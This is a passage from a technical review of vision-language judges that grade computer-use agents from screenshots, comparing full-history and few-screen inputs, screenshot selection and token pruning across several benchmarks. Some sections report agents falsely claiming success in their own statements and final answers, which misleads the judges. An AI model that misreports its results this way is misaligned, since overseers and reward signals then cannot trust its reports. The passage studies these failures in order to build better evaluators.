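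The reasoning errors in *CUARewardBench* cannot replace such a test. Dilution should mainly make a judge pass failed attempts, but in the decimal-separator example the judge rejected a successful one, and with that prompt GLM-4.5V rejected successful attempts more often than it passed failed ones. Dilution may still occur alongside other reasoning errors, but the overall error rate is weak evidence of its size.

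### The agent's own claims

The remaining cause, an agent's false report of success, doesn't depend on length. Lù and colleagues found that such reports sometimes mislead judges that see only the final page, and showing a judge every screen doesn't prevent this. When Yang and colleagues added the agent's responses to the *ZeroGUI* judge's input, precision fell from 53.7% to 44.3%.

Of the four causes, this one has the clearest evidence and the easiest remedy, which is to leave the comments out. But if the developer also leaves out the list of actions, the judge has to work out what the agent did from successive screenshots. In *CUARewardBench*, this led to nine of the 53 mistakes, including the one about the "OK" button. The benchmark recommends marking the position of each click on the screenshot. The mark shows what the agent did without repeating what the agent believed, so it is much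 less likely to mislead the judge.

### Do stronger models solve the problem?

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much longer desktop recordings. Each of its 305 tasks is divided into subgoals, 9.2 on average, that the agent has to complete in order, such as creating a spreadsheet, adding totals and inserting a chart. The recordings average 55 steps and run up to 149, and people labelled every step.

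In one request, the judge receives the agent's reasoning, its action and a screenshot for every step, with the action drawn on the screenshot. It judges each step instead of giving a single verdict on the attempt, identifying which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

A request averages about 145,000 input tokens, and the largest contain hundreds of screenshots and take up around 500 megabytes. Wang and colleagues could get only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to work with this set-up. Requests to Claude, Gemini and open models failed because they exceeded limits on request size, number of images or context window. These failures don't measure how well those models would have judged.

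The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, came close to human agreement on some questions and fell far short on others. The scores below are macro-F1 (maximum 100), which combines precision and recall and weights "yes" and "no" labels equally. The human column compares labels that two people assigned independently.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer |
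|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

By the end of the recording, the model had the right completion status for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the human reviewers. This is good evidence that a strong model can find the steps that matter among dozens of others. Switching off reasoning lowered the same model's accuracy to 83.8%.

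The model still had difficulty judging feasibility. People labelled the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, for example because a menu option didn't exist. The model did so in 9.7% of cases with reasoning switched off and only 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting, so more reasoning made the problem worse. Feasibility is partly a matter of judgement, because a subgoal can look infeasible until the agent opens the right submenu, but the human reviewers still agreed far more often.

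The *OSWorld-Pro* judge gets a list of subgoals that tells it what to look for, while an outcome reward model usually has the harder job of working this out from the instruction. Labeling each subgoal separately also avoids much of the risk of evidence dilution, because eight completed subgoals cannot outweigh a ninth that failed. But the judge also reads the agent's reasoning, so some of its agreement with people may come from accurate statements by the agent.

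The 94.1% agreement is for individual subgoals, and accuracy on whole attempts may differ. If errors were independent, the judge would get all nine or so subgoals right in about 57% of recordings, and a human reviewer would do so in about 66%. The share of correct overall verdicts should be higher, since a mistake about one subgoal doesn't change the verdict if the agent also failed another.

Wang and colleagues tried two other designs before settling on the single request. The first used a separate query for every combination of step and subgoal, roughly 500 for an average recording, plus further queries about feasibility, progress and completion. The second used one query per step, which included the subgoals the agent had worked on before. This reduced the number of queries to about 55, but they had to run one after another, and the judge repeatedly processed the same information. They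 dropped both designs because of the number of calls, the delay and the repeated work. They do not report that the single request was more accurate, so their choice is not evidence that judging everything at once gives better verdicts.

Cost is the remaining obstacle for training. Judging each of the 305 recordings once with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting cost about $250, or $0.82 per recording. At that price, judging four attempts at each of 1,024 tasks would cost around $3,400. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, would cost about $210 for the same number of attempts, and at its highest setting it got 91.2% of subgoals right.

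## Direct comparisons of few-screen and full-history judging

The judges described so far differ in model, prompt and test set, so we can't tell from their scores how much the number of screens matters. Three projects tested this more directly by having the same model judge from the end of the recording and from all of it. In *ZeroGUI*, the full history helped. In *SEAgent*, it helped one model but made the verdicts of two others much worse. In the tests of the Execution Video Reward Model (ExeVRM), a judge that reads recordings as video, the full history seemed to hurt, although much of that result comes from the test setup.

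### One screen or all of them

For *ZeroGUI*, Yang and colleagues randomly selected attempts at generated desktop tasks, labelled them by hand and compared four versions of their judge. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages, which fit a test set with 47 successful attempts or a multiple of 47. If the number was a larger multiple, all the counts would scale up by the same factor.

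| What the judge receives | Precision | Recall | Successes passed | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screen | 47.5% | 40.4% | 19 | 21 |
| All screens | 53.7% | 61.7% | 29 | 25 |
| All screens and the agent's statements | 44.3% | 74.5% | 35 | 44 |
| All screens, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 24 | 15 |

With all the screens, the judge recognised ten more successes but also passed four more failures. With a single screen, its main error was rejecting good attempts, unlike in the lamp purchase, where a judge with too little context passes a bad one. The prompt probably contributed, because in its worked example an attempt fails for lack of visible evidence, and one screen often doesn't show evidence for every requirement.

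The full history improved the judge's margin by at least 12 percentage points. The margin is recall minus the false-positive rate, and it measures how well a judge separates good attempts from bad ones. The exact improvement is unknown because the number of failures in the test set is unknown. Recall rose by 10/47, or 21 points. One version of the judge passed 44 failures, so the set contains at least that many, and the false-positive rate rose by at most 4/44, or 9 points. If there were only 47 successes, the gain in recall is probably real, but the six-point gain in precision could easily be chance.

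With voting, the judge answers four times, and the attempt passes only if every answer is yes. Voting removed ten of the 25 false passes and five of the 29 correct passes. Yang and colleagues did not try voting with the final screen alone.

They also trained an agent with each version of the judge and tested it on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and the VLC media player. The agent whose judge saw only the final screen did poorly. The other three solved 25.6%, 24.0% and 27.2% of the tasks, in the order of the table. These gaps are small: in the paper's main experiments, the same agent's score on all of OSWorld varied by about one point between runs, and scores on three programs should vary more.

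This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of screens, since the judge model and the attempts stay the same. However, it puts few-screen judging at a disadvantage because the *ZeroGUI* judge, unlike most last-screen judges, gets no list of actions. The attempts also had at most 15 steps, so the experiment doesn't test whether the judge would miss a decisive screen among 50.

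### GPT-4o improves and Qwen2.5-VL gets worse

For *SEAgent*, Sun and colleagues tested three general-purpose models as judges, giving each model either the last screenshot of an attempt or all of its screenshots. One test set was *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, the collection of web attempts labelled by experts. The other was two agents' attempts at the 339 feasible tasks in OSWorld, labelled by the benchmark's scripts. Sun and colleagues report precision and negative predictive value (NPV), the share of rejected attempts that really failed.

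These two figures don't directly give recall or the false-positive rate, but both can be estimated. If p is the share of attempts that succeeded and q the share that the judge passed, then

p = q × precision + (1 − q) × (1 − NPV)

The overall success rate, p, must therefore lie between the success rates of the passed and rejected attempts. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with all screens, these rates are 20.0% and 18.3%, so p is about 19%. The formula then gives q for each judge. Recall is q × precision / p, and the false-positive rate is q × (1 − precision) / (1 − p).

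| Judge on OSWorld attempts | Screens | Precision | NPV | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Last | 46.3% | 88.2% | 37 points |
| GPT-4o | All | 74.6% | 95.2% | 73 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Last | 41.5% | 86.9% | 30 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | All | 26.8% | 83.0% | 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Last | 37.3% | 85.2% | 22 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All | 20.0% | 81.7% | 3 points |
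| World State Model | All | 73.9% | 90.5% | 53 points |

When GPT-4o judged from all the screens instead of only the last one, its recall rose from about 51% to 80% and its false-positive rate fell from about 14% to 6%. This is the clearest evidence that the last screen leaves out information a capable judge can use.

The gain on web attempts was much smaller. GPT-4o's precision rose from 68.1% to 72.1%, while its NPV stayed at about 92%. One reason may be that the final web page shows more of the outcome. The comparison is also harder to interpret, because the two prompts probably differ in more than the number of screens. Li and colleagues report the same 68.1% as the benchmark's published score for GPT-4o, so Sun and colleagues probably took the figure from the benchmark. The benchmark's judge also reads the agent's actions and reasoning, which the full-history prompt leaves out.

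Both Qwen models judged worse when given the full history, and the smaller model's verdicts became almost worthless. On a subset of tasks in professional and office software, the attempts it rejected had succeeded slightly more often than those it passed (24.0% versus 23.5%).

Losing the list of actions can't fully explain this. In a separate test on the web attempts, Sun and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added more and more screenshots from the middle of each attempt. GPT-4o's average precision rose and Qwen2.5-VL's fell.

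Their explanation, that the context window was overloaded, fits other test results. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL judged better with every screen in *ZeroGUI*, where attempts had at most 15 steps. The 72-billion-parameter version also handled every screen of the short recordings in *CUARewardBench*. In the ExeVRM tests, even the smallest version got 64.5% right, compared with 50% for guessing, when given up to 100 screens reduced to 720 pixels in height. Qwen2.5-VL can therefore judge from a full history, at least when the screenshots are few or small enough.

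Sun and colleagues trained the World State Model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Given every screen, it had an estimated margin of 53 points, compared with 3 for the untrained model. Its training attempts all came from Chrome, but its precision was still 69.3% on the professional and office software. The main results do not include a last-screen version, but its average precision rose in the test with added screenshots, as GPT-4o's did, so it too seems to benefit from the history.

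Other researchers found it much stricter than Sun and colleagues did. In Sun and colleagues' own test, its estimated recall was about 57%, far higher than on *CUARewardBench*. On Li and colleagues' benchmark of 1,409 attempts, its recall was 26.1% and its precision was 89.7%.

### The full history on smaller screens

Song and colleagues gave untrained Qwen3-VL models either one or two screens at 720p or every screen at 360p, which has a quarter as many pixels. They shrank the screens in the full history because at 720p they did not fit in a single graphics processor's memory. On a set of recordings from Ubuntu, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 55.0% of the time with the last screen and 50.0% with the full history and the *ZeroGUI* prompt. On recordings from Mac and Windows, the figures were 68.0% and 63.5%.

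The judges differed in more than the number of screens. The full-history judges received smaller images and no list of actions, while the few-screen judges received a list of actions, in some cases with the agent's reasoning at each step. The prompts also differed. The comparison therefore can't show which of these differences lowered the accuracy.

The accuracies are also hard to compare with ExeVRM's own. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of attempts that succeeded:

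p = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall × (2 − 1/precision))

For the untrained judges, this gives 91 successes among 200 Ubuntu recordings and 151 among 200 from Mac and Windows. For ExeVRM, it gives 100 out of 200 in both groups. Song and colleagues evidently used different recordings or labels for ExeVRM than for the untrained judges. With 151 successes in 200, a judge that passed every recording would be right 75.5% of the time, more often than all but one of the untrained judges in the Mac and Windows group.

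Balanced accuracy corrects for differences in the share of successes. It averages the share of successes that the judge passes and the share of failures that it rejects, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. The table gives balanced accuracy for the untrained models, calculated from the published results.

| Screens and prompt | Ubuntu, 4B model | Ubuntu, 8B model | Mac and Windows, 4B model | Mac and Windows, 8B model |
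|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last screen at 720p | 59% | 56% | 65% | 60% |
| First and last screens at 720p | 59% | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| All screens at 360p, *SEAgent* prompt | 49% | 48% | 57% | 57% |
| All screens at 360p, *ZeroGUI* prompt | 47% | 51% | 57% | 60% |
| All screens at 720p, main test | 73% | 69% | 75% | 67% |

After the correction, the last-screen judge no longer scores higher than the *ZeroGUI* prompt for the 8B model on Mac and Windows, where both score 60%. In the other three columns, the last-screen judge still scores higher than either full-history judge at 360p.

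The full history does better in the bottom row, which comes from Song and colleagues' main test, where the same untrained models saw up to 100 screens at 720p. It beats the last screen by 7 to 13 points in every column, and beats the first and last screens together in three of the four columns. This comparison is not controlled either, because the main test has 100 successes in each group of 200 and may use a different prompt. But the result makes it hard to attribute the poor results at 360p to the full history itself.

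Resolution doesn't fully explain the untrained models' results. After training, Song and colleagues' two models judged 79.3% and 81.5% of attempts correctly at 360p, compared with 80.1% and 84.7% at 720p with redundant image content removed. The 360p images therefore still contained most of the evidence the models needed. The untrained models were apparently worse at using it, or had less suitable prompts.

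Another weakness is that the comparison with one or two screens contains no real failures. The recordings in both groups are successful demonstrations. To create failed examples, Song and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a plausible instruction for a recording that its actions do not carry out. The judge has to notice that the agent did a different task, and a list of actions may be enough to show this. This is a poor test of whether a judge can find one wrong step in an otherwise correct attempt, like the reverted address in the lamp purchase. ExeVRM was also trained on failures made this way, which may have inflated its scores. The benchmark has a group of real agent attempts labelled by scripts, but this comparison does not include it.

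### Two descriptions of the *ZeroGUI* judge

When Li and colleagues tested the *ZeroGUI* judge with only the final two screens, they wrote that this matched its original configuration.

The *ZeroGUI* paper contradicts this. Its judge receives every screenshot, and its experiment with only the final screen is meant to show that a shorter input works less well. The model card for OpenGVLab's *ZeroGUI-OSWorld-7B*, one of the agents trained in the project, also describes the reward as based on "trajectory screenshots" and mentions no limit of two. Song and colleagues also treat *ZeroGUI* as a full-history judge. An option in the released code might explain the two-screen version, but that version would still not be the method in the paper.

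The description may come from grouping several systems together. Li and colleagues say the approach uses "screenshots or structural page information" from the last states. Structural page information fits *WebRL*, which they cite for the same approach and whose judge reads the HTML of the final page.

The mix-up limits what their benchmark can show, because the main table has no judge that gets the full history in one prompt. It compares *OS-Themis* with the two-screen judge and with the procedure from *DigiRL*, which stands in for judges that use the whole trajectory. But the *DigiRL* judge gets one screen per query, so it can't overlook a screen among 50 others in the same prompt. Its average accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 73.9% for the two-screen judge, is therefore not evidence against putting the full history into one prompt.

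The appendix adds a full-history judge, the World State Model, which was right on 61.8% of attempts. The smallest two-screen judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right on 75.4%. The two judges also differ in base model and training, so the gap does not isolate the effect of seeing the full history.

Li and colleagues also trained agents with both types of judge and tested them on AndroidWorld's phone tasks. A 4-billion-parameter agent scored higher when trained with the World State Model (47.8% against 46.1%), while an 8-billion-parameter agent scored higher with the two-screen judge (51.7% against 50.0%). Neither result is a reason to prefer one input format, and the judges also differed in size. The two-screen judge ran on a model with 235 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the World State Model has.

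### Which problem is better documented?

The evidence is stronger that judging from a few screens loses information. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and GPT-4o both judged clearly better when they saw every screen of the same attempts. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their most accurate two-screen judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, missed 29% of the successful attempts and passed about 12% of the failed ones. It was right on 84.7% of web attempts but only 76.5% of Ubuntu attempts. GPT-4o similarly gained more from the full history on the desktop than on the web.

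The evidence against full-history judging is weaker. Untrained Qwen2.5-VL failed badly in Sun and colleagues' tests, probably because its context window was overloaded. That result still matters to developers who plan to use an older open model. Full-history judging also did poorly in Song and colleagues' comparison, but with smaller images and less text. A developer can fix either problem without going back to two screens.

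Neither remedy would cure evidence dilution. But dilution should make judges too lenient, and the known errors of trained full-history judges are often too strict. The World State Model rejects most successful attempts. Song and colleagues report that ExeVRM has trouble with long attempts in which the agent fails several times before it succeeds, for example when it clicks the cells around the right one in a spreadsheet first. The judge may treat these early mistakes as a sign that the whole attempt failed, so irrelevant steps can make a judge too strict as well as too lenient.

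One result from Li and colleagues points to dilution. When *OS-Themis* checked every step instead of a selected few, its precision fell from 92.8% to 79.7%. However, the component that selects the steps also writes what each one should achieve. Removing only these goals lowered precision to 84.6%, so vaguer checks may explain much of the larger drop.

This evidence comes mainly from short attempts. *ZeroGUI* stopped attempts at 15 steps, Sun and colleagues' tasks take a human expert fewer than 20 steps, and the attempts in Li and colleagues' benchmark average about 20. The case against the full history should be strongest at 50 or 100 steps, but none of the three comparisons includes results by attempt length. The *OSWorld-Pro* recordings were long enough to test this, but Wang and colleagues did not also test their judge on the last few screens alone.

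## Selecting key screenshots and removing redundant image content

Developers can show the judge evidence from the middle of a long attempt without filling the prompt if they first remove what the judge doesn't need. WebJudge, a judge for web agents, scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps only those above a threshold. ExeVRM keeps a screenshot from every step but removes parts of the images, such as blank backgrounds and menus that haven't changed. Both then give one verdict on the attempt.

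### How WebJudge chooses screenshots

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced WebJudge together with Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The judge works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and lists its key points, meaning the requirements that the instruction states explicitly.
2. A vision-language model looks at one screenshot at a time, along with the instruction and the key points. It describes the screenshot, explains whether it shows steps or evidence needed for the task, and rates its relevance from 1 to 5.
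3. A final query contains the instruction, the key points, the list of actions, and every screenshot that scored at least 3, with the reasons for its score. The model answers "success" or "failure".

*FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agent memory that uses WebJudge for evaluation, reports that the official version of WebJudge keeps at most fifty screenshots. The cap can matter because OpenAI's Operator, one of the agents in the original tests, often produced more than 100 screenshots per attempt. Fifty full-size screenshots would still take 100,000 tokens or more, so the prompt becomes short only if most screenshots score below 3.

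WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because Xue and colleagues found that these answers often contained false claims. In one attempt, the user wanted Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, but the agent's answer listed cars in Wisconsin and California.

The instructions for the final verdict are strict about filters. If the user asks for products under $50 and the agent sets the limit to $25, the attempt fails, even though every product shown costs less than $50. Words such as "cheapest" normally require the agent to use the website's sort function. These rules suit the benchmark well, since Xue and colleagues attributed 57.7% of Operator's failures to errors in filtering or sorting.

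Selection shortens the final prompt but doesn't reduce the total work, because the model has to read every screenshot once to score it and then read the selected ones again. The 41-screen lamp purchase takes 43 queries: one for the key points, 41 for the screenshots and one for the verdict. To lower the cost, Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that does only the scoring. A larger model still extracts the key points and gives the verdict, which takes two queries however long the attempt is.

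### Agreement with human labels

Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on attempts by six web agents. At least two people labelled each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. In the table, the gap is the average difference between an agent's success rate according to the judge and according to people. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model that scores screenshots | Model that gives the verdict | Agreement | Gap | Recall | False-positive rate |
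|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 83.6% | 7.8 points | 89% | 20% |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 85.7% | 3.8 points | 77% | 9% |
| WebJudge-7B | o4-mini | 87.0% | 3.9 points | 78% | 8% |

The calculation uses two equations, with all quantities as shares of all attempts:

false passes + false rejections = 1 − agreement

false passes − false rejections = success rate according to the judge − success rate according to people

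With GPT-4o, the judge disagreed with people on 16.4% of attempts and overestimated the success rate by 7.8 points. It therefore wrongly passed about 12.1% of all attempts and wrongly rejected about 4.3%. Since people judged 39.2% of the attempts successful, the judge's recall was 89% and its false-positive rate was 20%.

GPT-4o overestimated the success rate of all six agents, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, underestimated all six. Their margins are nearly equal, at 69 and 68 points. Using o4-mini made the judge stricter and brought its estimated success rates closer to the human figures, but hardly improved its ability to separate successful attempts from failed ones. WebJudge-7B's margin is slightly larger, at 71 points.

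Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B on attempts by some of the same agents they tested it on, and those agents produced half of the attempts behind its 87.0% agreement. This doesn't seem to have inflated the result much. On the other three agents, agreement was 86.0%, still higher than the 84.1% when o4-mini did the scoring.

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later evaluated its own web agent with a WebJudge-style judge based on a newer open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and compared 150 of the judge's verdicts with human labels. The judge agreed with the human labels on 129 attempts (86.0%). It wrongly passed 7 and wrongly rejected 14, so it underestimated the success rate by 4.7 percentage points.

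The seven false passes are 4.7% of all 150 attempts, but the false-positive rate is higher because it is the share of failed attempts that were wrongly passed. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 succeeded. If half did, the false-positive rate would be 9% and the recall 81%, close to the original results with o4-mini. With only 150 attempts, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 80% to 91%. The check therefore shows that an open model can run the method about as well as o4-mini did, but not which of the two is better.

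### Is selection the reason?

Xue and colleagues also tested two older judges on the same attempts: Pan and colleagues' last-screen judge and the judge from WebVoyager, an earlier web benchmark. The WebVoyager judge reads all the screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions.

| Judge | All agents, GPT-4o | All agents, o4-mini | Operator only, GPT-4o | Operator only, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
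| Last screen | 79.4% | 79.5% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| All screens and final answer | 73.9% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| WebJudge | 83.6% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 83.7% |

The averages for the WebVoyager judge cover only five agents, because the sixth gives no final answer. On Operator's long attempts, this judge agreed with people more often than the last-screen judge did, by five points with each model. This supports the finding from the other comparisons that the last screen leaves out useful evidence.

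WebJudge did better than both, but selecting screenshots may not be the only reason. It also gets a list of key points and detailed rules about filters, and it doesn't read the final answer. Xue and colleagues blame false final answers for many of the runs that the WebVoyager judge mistakenly passed. The published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, which would require testing the same judge with the same key points, rules and actions, once with the selected screenshots and once with all of them.

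Xue and colleagues also grouped Operator's attempts by length, which the comparisons in *ZeroGUI*, *SEAgent* and *OS-Themis* did not do. Agreement fell sharply with length for the two older judges, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps. Xue and colleagues attribute the decline to one older judge receiving too many screenshots and the other too few.

The mix of successes and failures could also explain some of the drop in agreement on long attempts. Operator's failed attempts took nearly twice as many steps as its successful ones, so failures were more common among the long attempts. A lenient judge makes most of its mistakes on failures, so its agreement with people would fall on long attempts even if length itself made no difference. Separate recall and false-positive rates for each length would show whether length matters.

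Results on *AGENTREWARDBENCH* are less favourable to WebJudge. With GPT-4o, it reached 73.7% precision and 71.2% recall. Lù and colleagues' best last-page judge, which also used GPT-4o but read the page as text, reached 69.8% and 83.1%. If 27% of the attempts succeeded, as in the benchmark's test set, WebJudge's margin (recall minus false-positive rate) was about 62 points and the last-page judge's about 70. WebJudge was more precise mainly because it rejected more attempts. With o4-mini, it was even stricter. Its precision rose to 82.0%, but its recall fell to 47.8%, so it missed more than half of the successful attempts.

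### When the deciding screen is left out

WebJudge leaves a screenshot that scores 2 out of the final query, and no model can then recover what the screenshot showed. A last-screen judge has the same problem, although WebJudge selects what to leave out more carefully.

In the lamp purchase, the key points would be the desk lamp, the discount code and delivery to the office. The invented scores below show how a sensible scoring model could still discard the wrong screen.

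| Screen | What it shows | Relevance | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 5 | A page of floor lamps | 2 | No |
| After step 22 | A message that the shop accepted the code | 5 | Yes |
| After step 30 | Checkout with the lamp, the reduced price and the office address | 5 | Yes |
| After step 31 | Delivery options, with the home address in small type | 2 | No |
| After step 40 | "Thank you for your order" | 4 | Yes |

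All three selected screens point to success. The list of actions adds only that the agent chose faster delivery, which looks harmless. The judge would reasonably pass the attempt based on this evidence.

Scoring screens one at a time makes this mistake more likely. The model rates the screen after step 31 without the previous screen, so it can't detect that the address has changed. It is prompted to rate whether a screenshot shows steps or evidence needed to complete the task, and a page where a requirement has stopped being met may not appear to show either. The filter is then more likely to keep screens that show progress than screens that show something going wrong. This bias would make the judge more likely to pass failed attempts, though Xue and colleagues don't test for it.

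Selecting screenshots by key points can also miss side effects. The prompt for extracting key points tells the model to include only what the instruction states, and a request for a lamp wouldn't mention memberships. If the agent signs up for a membership at step 15, the screenshot of that page therefore matches no key point, though the judge could still catch the sign-up from the list of actions.

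Missing screens can also lead to false rejections. For example, an instruction may have three requirements, each visible on a different screen. If the scoring model keeps each of those screens with 90% probability and its errors are independent, all three reach the judge in only 73% of successful attempts (0.9³). A strict judge would reject many of the remaining attempts.

A comparison within the *AGENTREWARDBENCH* results suggests that this happens. It covers two versions of WebJudge that differed only in the model that scored the screenshots; GPT-4o extracted the key points and gave the verdict in both. With GPT-4o as the scorer, recall was 71.2% and precision 73.7%. With WebJudge-7B, recall fell to 58.0%, while precision rose slightly to 75.7%. Recall fell most, from 46.2% to 26.9%, on WorkArena++, whose tasks combine several smaller ones. WebJudge-7B was trained to score screenshots on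 Online-Mind2Web attempts and apparently did this less well on other websites and software.

A lower threshold would keep more of the screens that decide the outcome. With the invented scores above, lowering it from 3 to 2 would keep the reverted address, but also the page of floor lamps and probably many others like it. With a threshold of 1, WebJudge would send every screenshot up to the cap, making it a full-history judge with a list of key points.

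### Removing patches instead of screenshots

ExeVRM uses a screenshot from after every action instead of selecting key ones. Song and colleagues join these screenshots into a video that plays at one frame per second. The judge, a trained version of Qwen3-VL with either 4 or 8 billion parameters, receives only this video and the instruction, not the agent's actions or comments.

At 720p, each frame takes 880 tokens, and the model merges each pair of neighbouring frames, so a 100-frame video takes about 44,000 tokens. This fits into Qwen3-VL's context window, but training on such long inputs needs a lot of memory. Song and colleagues therefore remove tokens for large uniform areas within a frame (spatial pruning) and for areas that haven't changed since an earlier frame (temporal pruning).

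Both methods work on patches, the small squares into which the model divides an image. The model's vision encoder turns each patch into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch looks like. Pruning happens after this step, so the encoder still processes every patch, but the language model does less computation because it receives a shorter sequence.

### Spatial pruning

Spatial pruning compares each patch with the patches directly above, below, left and right of it. It joins two neighbouring patches a and b if their feature vectors are close together:

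‖P(a) − P(b)‖ < 0.3

Here P(a) is the feature vector of patch a, and the double bars mean Euclidean distance. Patches connected through a chain of such neighbours form a group. The method removes every group of more than 40 patches and keeps everything else.

In the small example below, each patch has a single number instead of a vector, and the size limit is 5 instead of 40. The grid could be part of the checkout page, with the address in the middle.

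| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.1 | **0.9** | **1.6** | 0.2 |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The ten outer patches differ from their neighbours by at most 0.1, so they form one group. The method removes this group because it has more than 5 patches. The two patches in bold differ from each other by 0.7 and from the background by even more, so each forms its own group and the method keeps both.

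Two dissimilar patches can end up in the same group if a chain of small differences connects them. A background that fades slowly from white to blue could therefore form one large group and disappear. According to Song and colleagues' formula, a higher distance threshold joins more patches and removes more of the image, although they describe a lower threshold as the more aggressive setting.

### Temporal pruning

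Temporal pruning follows one position on the screen through the video. It always keeps the patch from the first frame. For each later frame, it calculates the cosine similarity between the current patch v and the last version it kept, r:

sim(r, v) = (r · v) / (‖r‖ ‖v‖)

If the similarity is greater than 0.9999, the method drops the current patch. Otherwise it keeps the patch, which becomes the new r. A cosine similarity of 0.9999 corresponds to an angle of about 0.8 degrees between the two vectors, so the method keeps a patch even if it has changed only slightly.

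For the lamp purchase, the position of the address line might look like this, with vectors of two numbers and a video that starts after step 29:

| Frame | What the patch shows | Vector | Similarity to last kept version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 29 | Office address | (1, 0) | None (first frame) | Keep |
| After step 30 | Office address | (1, 0) | 1.0 | Drop |
| After step 31 | Home address | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | Keep |
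| After step 32 | Payment page | (0, 1) | 0.6 | Keep |

This is close to the ideal case. Most of the checkout page looks the same after the reload, so the method drops most of it and keeps the new address among the few remaining patches, without having to identify the address as important. Temporal pruning saves little when the agent scrolls or opens a new page, because nearly every position changes at once.

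Comparing each patch with its last kept version, instead of with the previous frame, prevents gradual changes from being missed. Suppose the patch's vector turns by 0.5 degrees in every frame. A comparison of neighbouring frames would drop every new version because each change is so small. Compared with the last kept version, the vector has turned a full degree after two frames, so the patch is kept.

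When Song and colleagues use both methods, they keep a patch only if it passes both tests. The model merges two neighbouring frames, so one token covers the same position in both, and that token is removed if spatial pruning marks the position for removal in either frame. A short message that pops up over a blank part of the page could therefore disappear, because its position was part of a large uniform area in the frame before. In the lamp purchase, this could happen to the message that the shop accepted the discount code. The address is safer because its position contains text both before and after the reload.

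ExeVRM also loses whole screens when an attempt is very long. In the main tests, it receives at most 100 frames, sampled at regular intervals if the attempt has more. It would miss a third of the frames in a 150-frame attempt, regardless of what those frames showed.

### Training on mismatched instructions

The training data, ExeVR-53k, contains about 53,000 videos, each with an instruction and a verdict. About 23,000 come from AgentNet, a collection of tasks people carried out on Windows, Mac and Ubuntu computers. Another 7,000 come from ScaleCUA, which covers several platforms including Android. The remaining 23,000 are attempts by 30 agents at 361 OSWorld tasks, with verdicts from the benchmark's scripts.

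AgentNet and ScaleCUA contain almost no failures, so Song and colleagues create them by pairing recordings with mismatched instructions written by GPT-5.2. If a recording shows someone making a heading bold, for example, the new instruction might ask for italics. GPT-5.2 also explains the mismatch and names the step where it becomes clear, and Song and colleagues use this to train the judge to locate errors. People then checked the new pairs, and every pair in an audited subset was correct.

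The method takes little effort and produces failures that look just like successes. About half of the examples from AgentNet and ScaleCUA have a mismatched instruction, which makes about 15,000 failures. 68% of the OSWorld attempts failed, which adds about 16,000 real failures.

Mismatched instructions train the judge to compare what happened with what the user wanted, but only the real failures give it examples of an agent doing the right task but missing one detail.

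### Results and rival models

The test set contains 789 videos from the same sources, about half of them successful. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column covers only real agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks.

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy on real agent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExeVRM 8B | 84.7% | 87.7% | 18% | 82.5% |
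| ExeVRM 4B | 80.1% | 82.5% | 22% | 77.8% |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 80.3% | 74.7% | 14% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | 76.7% | 27% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 66.5% | 14% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 56.7% | 11% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untrained | 72.9% | 71.3% | 25% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 67.7% | 49.9% | 14% | 71.4% |

ExeVRM 8B had the highest accuracy, 4.4 points ahead of ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro. Its recall was higher, but it also wrongly passed a larger share of the failures than Seed-2.0 Pro or GPT-5.2 did. For a policy that succeeds once in ten attempts, ExeVRM's precision would be about 35% and Seed-2.0 Pro's about 37%, though ExeVRM would still recognise more of the successes. The other models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may judge better.

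ExeVRM 8B led in three of the four groups, by 5.5 to 8 points, but on real agent attempts (the last column) it was less accurate than Seed-2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro and level with GPT-5.2. The failures in the three groups where it led come from mismatched instructions like the ones it had seen in training, and the general models had not been trained on such examples.

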